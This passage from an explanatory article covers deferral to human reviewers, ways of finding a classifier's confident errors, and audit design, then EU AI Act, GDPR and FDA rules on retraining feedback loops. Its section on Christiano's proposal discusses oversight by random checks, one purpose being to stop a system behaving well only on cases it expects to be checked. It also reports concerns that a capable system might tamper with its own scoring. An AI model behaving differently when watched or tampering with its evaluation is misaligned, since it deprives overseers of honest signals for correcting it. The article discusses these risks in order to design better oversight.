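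Attenberg and colleagues compared this with a standard check, in which people examined pages spread evenly across the range of confidence scores. For hate speech, 27% of the workers' submissions were errors, compared with 9% of the pages in the standard check. For adult content, the figures were just over 25% and 16%. In a quarter of the errors that workers found, the classifier was 100% confident that the page was harmless. The standard check mostly found errors near the decision boundary.

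The errors the workers found also had patterns that a model could learn. But a model trained on them did poorly on errors from the standard check, and vice versa, so the two methods found different kinds of mistakes.

The 27% is the share of errors among pages that people picked to fool the classifier, so the firm would still need a random sample to estimate the overall error rate. The method suits web pages better than insurance claims because anyone can search the web, whereas an insurer's staff would have to invent claims, which might not resemble real ones. *Contradict the Machine* (Vandenhof and Law, 2019) gave workers more guidance by showing them rules and asking for counterexamples. It reports that this found confident errors more efficiently than existing methods on three datasets.

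A program can also search through cases that the system has already decided. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a classifier trained on pictures of black dogs and of white and brown cats. It may learn to go by colour alone and confidently label a white dog as a cat. Errors like this come in groups, so finding one helps to locate the others.

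Their method first sorts the confident decisions into groups with similar features and confidence scores, and a person checks one case from each group. The program then repeatedly picks the group to check next, favoring groups with a high error rate so far and groups with too few checks for that rate to be certain. It gives older results less weight, because each error found leaves fewer in the group.

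For the insurer, one group might be battery claims with scores between 0.95 and 0.97. Once the search was focused on battery claims, 80 reviews would find about 32 errors, whereas 80 random audits would find two or three. But this works only if the recorded features distinguish the cases that go wrong. If battery claims looked like any other electrical claim on the form, Lakkaraju and colleagues' reasoning implies that the search would do no better than picking claims at random.

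Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, report that this search found more errors than simpler methods but tended to return near-duplicates. In one image test, most of the first five errors found by the best possible search of this kind were tabby cats near a cage. Their method gives little credit for an error that closely resembles one already found, and more for errors that represent many other cases. It scored better than the earlier approach on four datasets, but on their own measure of coverage.

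Whether near-duplicates are a waste depends on what the operator wants. The insurer doesn't need a 32nd example to learn that battery claims are a problem. But each of those claims belongs to a customer who got the wrong decision, and the next model may need many of them as training examples. Attenberg and colleagues warn that loading the training data with a model's worst mistakes can make some models much worse, so developers can't simply add everything a search finds.

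### Christiano's proposal

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed using random selection for all human oversight of a system. In his scheme, described in Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*, the system consults a person about each decision with a very small probability, such as 0.001%. For every decision, it predicts what the person would say if consulted and acts on that prediction. It trains on the person's occasional real answers.

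The training cases are picked at random, not by a confidence threshold, so they resemble the cases the system decides alone. If the system can't predict which cases a person will see, it can't behave well only on those. The person can answer long after the system has acted, so they can take hours over a decision the system made in seconds, and one person can oversee many systems.

A rate of 0.001% would be far too low for the insurer, which would consult a person about one claim every ten days and about a battery claim once every 200 days. Christiano accepts that weak systems may need regular consultation. He expects more advanced ones to need less, because they could predict people's answers from general knowledge. For example, someone asked to be careful with some boxes does not need training examples of dropped boxes to know that dropping them is wrong.

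The system could still predict the wrong answer, or correctly predict a person's mistake. People should make fewer mistakes when they deliberate longer. To test whether the system's predictions are good enough, Christiano suggests that the operator record the circumstances of some decisions, have people deliberate about them at length, and check whether the system or a person deciding at normal speed comes closer to the result. An insurer could do this with a panel that spends an hour on each claim.

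The scheme also needs labels that the system has not influenced. Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, argues that people must produce the label without seeing the system's answer, because a prediction they see could make itself come true. The answer should stay in isolated storage until someone has recorded the label. Alex Turner objected that storage and scoring happen on physical machines, which a sufficiently capable system might tamper with. Dai replied that the precautions should still lower the risk, but later called the underlying problem harder than expected. A claims model is very unlikely to tamper with its own scoring, but a reviewer could easily see its suggestion before recording the label.

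A more general objection is that random checks can miss rare disasters. If people check a random 1% of decisions, on average 99 cases of any given type go unchecked before they see the first one, however rare the type is. At 0.001%, the average is 99,999. This may be acceptable when each mistake is small and the operator can reverse it, as with many insurance claims, but not when a driverless car fails to recognise one kind of pedestrian. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) limits a similar argument for continuous training to low-stakes settings, where a few mistakes are tolerable.

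*Learning with catastrophes* (Christiano, 2016) deals with failures that must not happen even once. Before the system acts in the real world, a second program invents situations to try to make it fail disastrously. Each disastrous failure it causes becomes a training example with a penalty, and the system goes ahead only after the second program has failed several times in a row. This requires a judge who can recognise a disaster from a record of what happened. Christiano writes that the approach has serious problems and can't work by itself. The search can require too much computation as disasters become extremely rare, according to Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*. Users might also search harder for failures than the developers did.

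### Blind review, double review and records

An audit of a random sample means little if the auditors see the system's answer first, because people tend to adopt suggestions. In a blind review, they see only the case file. The insurer should also mix audited claims into the ordinary queue without marking them, because an auditor who knows that the system was confident about a claim can guess that its decision was probably right.

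Blind reviewers lose a suggestion that may have been useful, so some customers may get worse decisions. The insurer could limit this harm by hiding the suggestion on a random tenth of deferred claims, or 200 a day. If reviewers disagree with the system on 30% of those claims but on only 15% of the others, the difference shows how much the suggestions sway them, but not which decisions were better. Reviewers who have worked with the system for months may also have picked up its tendencies, as the people in the face experiment did.

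*Double review* means that two people decide the same case separately. Doing this for a random 5% of deferred claims would take 100 extra reviews a day. If each reviewer is wrong 8% of the time and their errors are independent, they will disagree on about 15 of the 100, and a third person can settle those. The insurer can also estimate the 8% error rate from the number of disagreements.

That estimate is too low if reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose both are wrong on 4% of claims, and each is wrong alone on another 4%. They disagree on 8% of claims, so the same calculation gives an error rate of about 4%, half of each reviewer's true rate of 8%. This could easily happen if one misleading instruction in the staff manual caused the errors.

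The insurer can use these checks properly only if it knows where each label came from. For every label, it should record:

- whether a person made the decision or the system did
- what suggestion and score the screen showed, and which version of the model produced them
- who reviewed the claim
- whether the claim arrived through deferral, an audit or a search, and its chance of selection

These records cost little to store, and the insurer can rarely reconstruct them later. With them, developers can drop labels from reviewers who saw a bad suggestion, or calculate the weights for an audit. Methods for finding corrupted labels after the fact did poorly in the simulations covered earlier. The records don't show whether a suggestion changed a reviewer's mind.

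### Testing a new version before it goes live

To compare the current model with a possible replacement, the insurer needs a test set that it never uses for training. It can select claims at random from all 10,000 daily claims and have people label them blind, with double review. Because it selects them regardless of confidence score, the set includes claims that either model would automate.

The main cost is paying for careful labels that can't be used to train the model. Detecting small improvements also requires a large set. Among 560 automated claims, cutting the error rate from 3% to 2% would reduce the expected number of errors from 17 to 11, and chance alone could easily produce that difference between two samples. Testing both versions of the model on the same claims removes some of that random variation.

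A test set also goes out of date. If the insurer assembled its test set before home batteries became common, the set would not reveal the problem with battery claims. And if developers try 50 versions and keep the one with the best score, part of that score will be luck, so they need a final check on claims that they didn't use to compare the versions.

Retraining often comes with a new threshold, which makes it hard to tell which change affected the error rate. The insurer could instead install the new model first, with a threshold that still defers 20% of claims, and consider a lower deferral rate later. In the meantime, reviewers would still be deciding the 1,000 claims a day that the system might automate next, so the insurer could compare their decisions with the model's answers without any extra reviews.

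In the earlier example, an improved model made 10 errors on those 1,000 claims and an overconfident one made 300. If reviewers are wrong on 8% of the claims, independently of the model, they would disagree with the improved model on about 90 claims and with the overconfident one on about 330. Imperfect reviewers could therefore still tell the two models apart, provided they didn't see the model's suggestions.

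Separate approval takes time, which is a serious drawback when cases change quickly. A platform facing a new scam may lose more by waiting two weeks for approval to lower a threshold than it would from a few extra errors. Approval also offers little protection if the manager who grants it is judged mainly on how much the company spends on reviewers.

### When reviewers' knowledge goes out of date

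An update can make reviewers worse at their job even if the new model is more accurate. Suppose the insurer's reviewers have learned that the system's suggestions are often wrong about water damage and usually right about theft, so they check water damage claims carefully and theft claims quickly. If an update reverses the pattern of errors, they will waste time on water damage and accept wrong suggestions about theft, which then enter the training data.

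Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, uses the term *update opacity* for cases in which users can't understand how or why an update changed a system's behaviour. In his example, a doctor sees two patients with the same symptoms and history, one before an update and one after, and the system gives them different diagnoses. The doctor can't assume the newer diagnosis is better. Hatherley cites research in which updates sharply reduced the accuracy of people working with a model until they learned how the new version behaved.

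An accuracy figure can hide new errors that a model update introduces. *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility* (Ötles, Denton and Wiens, 2023) gives an example with 11 patients. The old model is right about nine of them and the new one about ten, but the one patient the new model gets wrong is one the old model got right. A doctor who had learned to trust the system on such patients would now be misled.

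The compatibility measure, like AUC, compares pairs of patients, one who died and one who survived. Of the pairs the old model ranked correctly, it gives the share that the new model also ranks correctly. If the old model has an AUC of 0.80 and the new one 0.85, compatibility can be as low as 81%, so the better model could misrank almost a fifth of the pairs that the old model ranked correctly.

Ötles and colleagues added a penalty for such reversals to training. On intensive-care records, this raised compatibility by 0.019 (95% confidence interval 0.005 to 0.035), or about two more preserved rankings in every 100, compared with standard ways of choosing an update, without a significant loss of AUC. Compatibility is only a stand-in for how clinicians would react, and measuring it requires correct answers, which an insurer has for automated claims only if it audits them. If the labels contain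 reviewers' shared mistakes, the penalty will also help preserve those mistakes from one version to the next.

Hatherley also considers explanations of what changed and regularly updated reports on the model, and finds that both have risks or limits. A simpler measure is to retrain less often, since reviewers who face a new version every day never have time to learn its weaknesses. The insurer could also tell reviewers which types of claim the new version handles differently, and audit more claims until it knows how that version performs. Raising the audit rate from 1% to 5% for a week after each update would increase audits from 80 to 400 a day, and an insurer that retrained weekly would have to keep the higher rate permanently.

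## What law and official guidance require

The European Union's AI Act mentions feedback loops by name. Its most detailed rules are for *high-risk* systems. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, includes CV-sorting software and credit scoring that can deny someone a loan among its examples of these systems.

Many deferral systems fall outside the EU AI Act's high-risk category. The Act lists risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, but not claims for damaged home batteries. It exempts fraud detection from the entry on credit scoring, and it doesn't list content moderation. Keswani and colleagues describe a company that gradually automates its hiring. Its system would be high-risk even if people reviewed some of the cases. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, the Commission's draft guidelines treat human involvement as irrelevant to whether a system is high-risk.

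Suppose an employer builds its own hiring system that automatically rejects weak applications, defers uncertain ones to recruiters, and retrains every month on the recruiters' decisions.

### The rule on feedback loops

Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act applies to high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Developers must remove or reduce "as far as possible" the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for ..." (European Commission, *Article 15*). They must also take suitable measures against any feedback loops that remain.

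*Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination in High-Risk AI Systems* (Deman, 2026), a student paper, points out that the Act never defines "biased". If the word means systematic error, as in statistics, it covers a system that keeps rejecting good applicants because it has rarely seen their type of diploma. If it means unfairness to a legally protected group, the same system might fall outside the rule, unless the type of diploma correlates with ethnic origin.

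**Does monthly retraining count as continuing to learn?** In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) read Article 15(4) as applying to online learning, in which a model continuously updates itself as data arrive. They contrast this with offline models, which developers train once on a fixed dataset and never update. The employer's system fits neither description because it is retrained monthly.

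The wider reading of Article 15(4) fits the purpose of the rule better, because a biased label does the same damage whether the model learns from it immediately or three weeks later. The article also doesn't require the learning to be continuous. One of the Act's recitals (the explanatory passages before the binding articles) does support a narrow reading, because it describes adaptiveness as a system's ability to change while in use, and the employer's model stays the same until someone replaces it.

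Under a narrow reading, the employer would mainly escape the stricter "as far as possible" standard, but would still have to deal with the feedback loop. Article 10 requires developers to examine training data for harmful biases, especially where outputs influence future inputs, and to take appropriate measures against them. Nolte and colleagues add that loops in offline systems may still matter under Article 15(1), which requires consistent accuracy throughout a system's life.

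The history of the text suggests that a recruiter's decision counts if the recruiter saw the system's suggestion. The 2021 draft, quoted in *The Dangers of Computational Law and Cybersecurity* (2022), referred to "outputs used as an input for future operations", which describes assumed labels. The final version refers to outputs *influencing* input, which also describes a suggestion that sways a recruiter's decision, which then becomes a label.

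The Act's drafters probably meant "input" to include labels, because Article 10 uses almost the same phrase about feedback loops in its rules on training data. A lawyer for the employer could still object that a label isn't "input", since the Act defines input data as the data from which a system produces an output, and defines training data separately.

The rule may still apply if the employer hides the suggestion, because the system's choice of which applications to defer also determines which ones get labels. This can cause selection bias, which Nolte and colleagues list among the most common problems with feedback loops.

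*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) includes a compliance question for developers about which inputs a system learns from after deployment, with machine outputs, human feedback and decisions among the examples. The question is part of a research checklist that has no legal force.

Official guidance has so far dealt with other matters. The draft guidelines of May 2026 cover which systems are high-risk, and Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) reports that guidelines on compliance will follow. Technical standards could help, since a developer who follows an officially recognised one is presumed to comply. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) reports that three were available as drafts in May 2026, on risk management, cybersecurity and quality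 management. Most of the others were still in preparation.

### Oversight, logs and monitoring

Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, notice when it behaves oddly, and disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on its output.

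Being aware of a bias may do little to reduce it. In the quote-labelling experiment, telling workers that the suggestions came from AI made little difference to how many they adopted. Deman also notes that a badly designed interface can make automation bias worse.

Recruiters who see only the applications the system defers to them can't notice that it is confidently rejecting a whole group of good candidates. A review queue alone therefore seems a weak way to meet the duty to notice odd behaviour, although Article 14 doesn't specifically require random audits.

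Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the system works. Companies must generally keep these logs for at least six months. When a hiring system falls back on a recruiter, the recruiter's decision can stay in the training data for years, so the employer might still train on it after deleting the record of what the recruiter saw. The Act doesn't clearly require that record. It requires logs to identify the people who checked a result only for certain biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces at a distance.

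Article 72 also requires developers to collect and analyse data on how a system performs after release. Recital 155 of the Act says this helps address risks from systems that continue to learn. A monitoring plan that measured only agreement with recruiters would satisfy this duty poorly, because it would miss every error the system made confidently.

### When retraining needs a new assessment

Before releasing a high-risk system, the developer must show in a *conformity assessment* that the system meets the Act's requirements. Developers of hiring systems normally carry out the assessment themselves. A system needs a new assessment after a *substantial modification*, which is a change that the first assessment didn't plan for and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

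Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn don't count as substantial if the developer determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. The employer could document monthly retraining, the sources of its labels, and the tests each version must pass. If it later halved the deferral rate without having planned to, it might need a new assessment. *Update Opacity* (2026) lists new thresholds among the changes that can matter.

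This exemption uses the same words as Article 15(4). An employer that tried to avoid the rule on feedback loops by denying that its system "continues to learn" would have trouble claiming the exemption. It could still argue from the general definition that planned changes aren't substantial.

A fixed test before each update doesn't check everything. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) describes a credit system that accepts a change only if it does no worse on a set of tests. No bad change got through, but the paper calls this a weak test. The system also can't monitor bias, because its test data don't record protected characteristics.

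A company that buys a hiring tool and substantially modifies it, perhaps by retraining it on its own recruiters' decisions, can take on the developer's duties.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them. It is Regulation 2026/1744 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026) and entered into force on 27 July 2026 (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for standalone systems, such as hiring tools, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. Legislators wanted companies to have the necessary standards and guidelines before the duties applied (Danish Standards, *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*). The dates won't move again automatically if the standards are late (humanxai, 2026).

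Systems on the market before those dates generally have to comply only if their design later changes significantly. This gives companies a reason to release early. It also makes it more important whether retraining counts as a significant change, because an older system never had a conformity assessment and so has no approved list of planned changes.

### Change plans for medical devices in the United States

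The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has worked out in more detail what a developer should settle before retraining. Normally, a manufacturer needs new clearance for a significant change to a medical device. Since 2022, US law has let the FDA authorise a *predetermined change control plan* together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without applying again, as long as it follows the plan.

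The FDA's guidance for AI devices, finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, recommends that a plan have three parts:

- **The modifications.** The manufacturer lists the specific changes it intends to make, and says whether they will happen automatically and whether every hospital will get the same version.
- **The protocol.** This covers how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. It includes the performance that a new version must reach.
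- **The impact assessment.** The manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change, including the risk of bias, and considers how several changes might interact.

A general promise to keep improving the model with new data would not be specific enough. The plan also can't be used to change the device's purpose.

The guidance treats training data, tuning data (used to choose a model's settings) and test data separately. The manufacturer should explain how it will keep the test data independent and control access to them. Otherwise developers could gradually fit the model to the test cases without training on them.

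Testing on separate data can miss errors that the training and test labels share. Suppose a device suggests diagnoses from chest scans, and the manufacturer trains a new version on one hospital's records and tests it on another's. If the doctors at both hospitals saw the old version's suggestions, the new version could score well by repeating the old one's mistakes. The plan should also explain how the manufacturer establishes the correct diagnosis. Specialists who haven't seen the device's output would be a better source than the doctors who used it.

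The FDA examines the plan before the manufacturer uses it, whereas the EU employer mostly assesses its own. But the FDA's approach relies on developers to predict what they will need to change, which is harder when the cases keep changing.

### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already restricts decisions that are based *solely* on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. A company can make them only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

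The hiring system's automatic rejections are clearly automated decisions. Deferred applications are less clear, because the answer depends on how much the recruiter contributes. In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. The hiring system's suggestions could similarly count as automated decisions if the recruiter accepts nearly all of them.

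The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the restriction by letting companies make more decisions automatically if they provide safeguards, with tighter limits for sensitive data. The law treats a decision as solely automated if it involves no *meaningful* human involvement. The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, says in its guidance on AI and data protection that reviewers need the authority and competence to go against a recommendation. It warns that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system and can't show that they really assessed the case.

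The right to human intervention also affects the training data. Applicants who contest a rejection are unlikely to be typical of everyone the system rejects, so their cases form a skewed sample, like those of the customers described earlier who phone to demand a review. The employer has to review these cases, but it shouldn't treat the results as if they came from a random audit.

### Reusing case files for training

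Applicants send in CVs to get a job, so training a model on them is a further use. Unless the applicant consents or a law allows this use, the GDPR requires it to be compatible with the original purpose. The employer has to consider how closely the purposes are linked, what applicants would expect, how sensitive the data are, what the consequences could be, and what safeguards it has. Using the CVs to improve the employer's own hiring system is easier to justify than selling other companies a model trained on them.

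The French regulator, the CNIL, tells AI developers to carry out this compatibility test when they reuse data they collected for another purpose. Under its 2025 recommendations, a company's legitimate interests can justify developing AI if the use of personal data is necessary and people's own interests don't outweigh the company's. In its guidance on annotation, the CNIL also applies the GDPR's rules on accuracy and data minimisation to labels, so the employer should label only what it needs and check the quality of the labels.

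These limits can conflict with some of the technical advice. In the hospital simulations, keeping data from before deployment protected later models, but the GDPR doesn't let companies keep identifiable records longer than they need them. The employer would have to justify keeping old CVs, or remove enough detail that nobody could identify the applicants.

Checking for bias can also require sensitive data. To find out whether recruiters wrongly reject more applicants from one ethnic group, an employer needs to know who belongs to it. Deman reads the original AI Act as permitting such checks only if the developer also has a separate legal basis under the GDPR. The Omnibus has since extended the legal basis for some of this data processing, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

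### Does mandated review protect people?

These rules assume that a human reviewer can catch mistakes. The Lancet viewpoint *Who's really in the loop?*, published in June 2026 by Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues, argues that in health care such review is mostly "symbolic reassurance". According to Pakenham-Walsh (2026), they say clinicians lack the time to question an algorithm's output and often follow it even when other information contradicts it. They also argue that a single reviewer can't see harms to particular groups of patients. They want the organisations that design and deploy the tools to take more of the responsibility, and communities to have the power to suspend harmful systems.

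*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, 2026) describes a doctor who judges a thyroid lump to be a harmless cyst when the AI flags it as probably cancer. Accepting the AI's answer could lead to unnecessary treatment. Overriding it means extra paperwork, and blame if the AI turns out to be right, so even a doctor who trusts their own judgement has a reason to go along with the system.

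The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows how badly human review can fail outside medicine. According to Deman, the tax authorities used a self-learning system that treated nationality as a risk factor, and they wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that officials reviewed the high-risk applications by hand, but nobody told them why the system had flagged them.

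According to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), two physicians, Parsons and Rodman, argue that clinicians must stay accountable for treatment decisions even if AI becomes better at diagnosis. They say AI can't weigh a patient's circumstances, accept risk or take responsibility for the outcome. This is a reason to keep a person responsible even if that person rarely catches an error, but it doesn't show that a legal duty to review every case makes patients safer.

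Some of the disagreement is about what kind of review people mean. In a commentary summarised in Duke Health's *Comment*, van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen say that reviewers need knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and the practical ability to intervene. The law could require all four, but reviewers' time costs money, so companies have a reason to limit it.

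Even good working conditions don't guarantee that review helps. In the earlier example of repeated retraining, the same reviewers improved a weak model and made a strong one worse. The approval rate doesn't show whether review helps, because a reviewer who approves 99% of suggestions may be careless or may be working with a very good system. The critics' evidence is a good reason to measure how many errors reviewers catch and introduce, but it doesn't show that people would be safer without reviewers.

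### Duties about the decision and duties about the label

Both sides of this dispute focus mainly on the person whose case is under review. The law largely treats training a system on the resulting decision as a separate matter.

| Rule | Individual decision | Label it becomes |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | People must be able to understand and override the output | No direct duty |
| AI Act, Articles 10 and 15(4) | No direct duty | Developers must look for bias and address feedback loops |
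| AI Act, logs and monitoring | Records help to trace what happened | Monitoring may reveal bad labels |
| GDPR, Article 22 | People can contest some automated decisions | No direct duty |
| GDPR, reuse and accuracy | Personal data must be accurate | Training needs a legal basis and accurate data |
| FDA change plans | No direct duty | Manufacturers describe how they label, separate and test data |

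Suppose a recruiter follows a wrong suggestion and rejects a good applicant. The applicant complains, and a second recruiter invites her to an interview. This corrects the decision, but her application may still be labelled "reject" in the training data.

A job applicant whose rejection became a training label could ask the employer to correct it under the GDPR, as long as the record still identifies her. The employer might reply that the record is accurate, since a recruiter did reject her. That reply would be weak if the employer is training the system to treat the rejection as the correct decision. Article 10 of the AI Act will also require training data to be as free of errors as possible. But her complaint would correct at most one label. If the automated suggestion that misled her recruiter also misled recruiters about 50 other applicants who never complained, their rejections will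 stay in the training data unless the employer looks for them.
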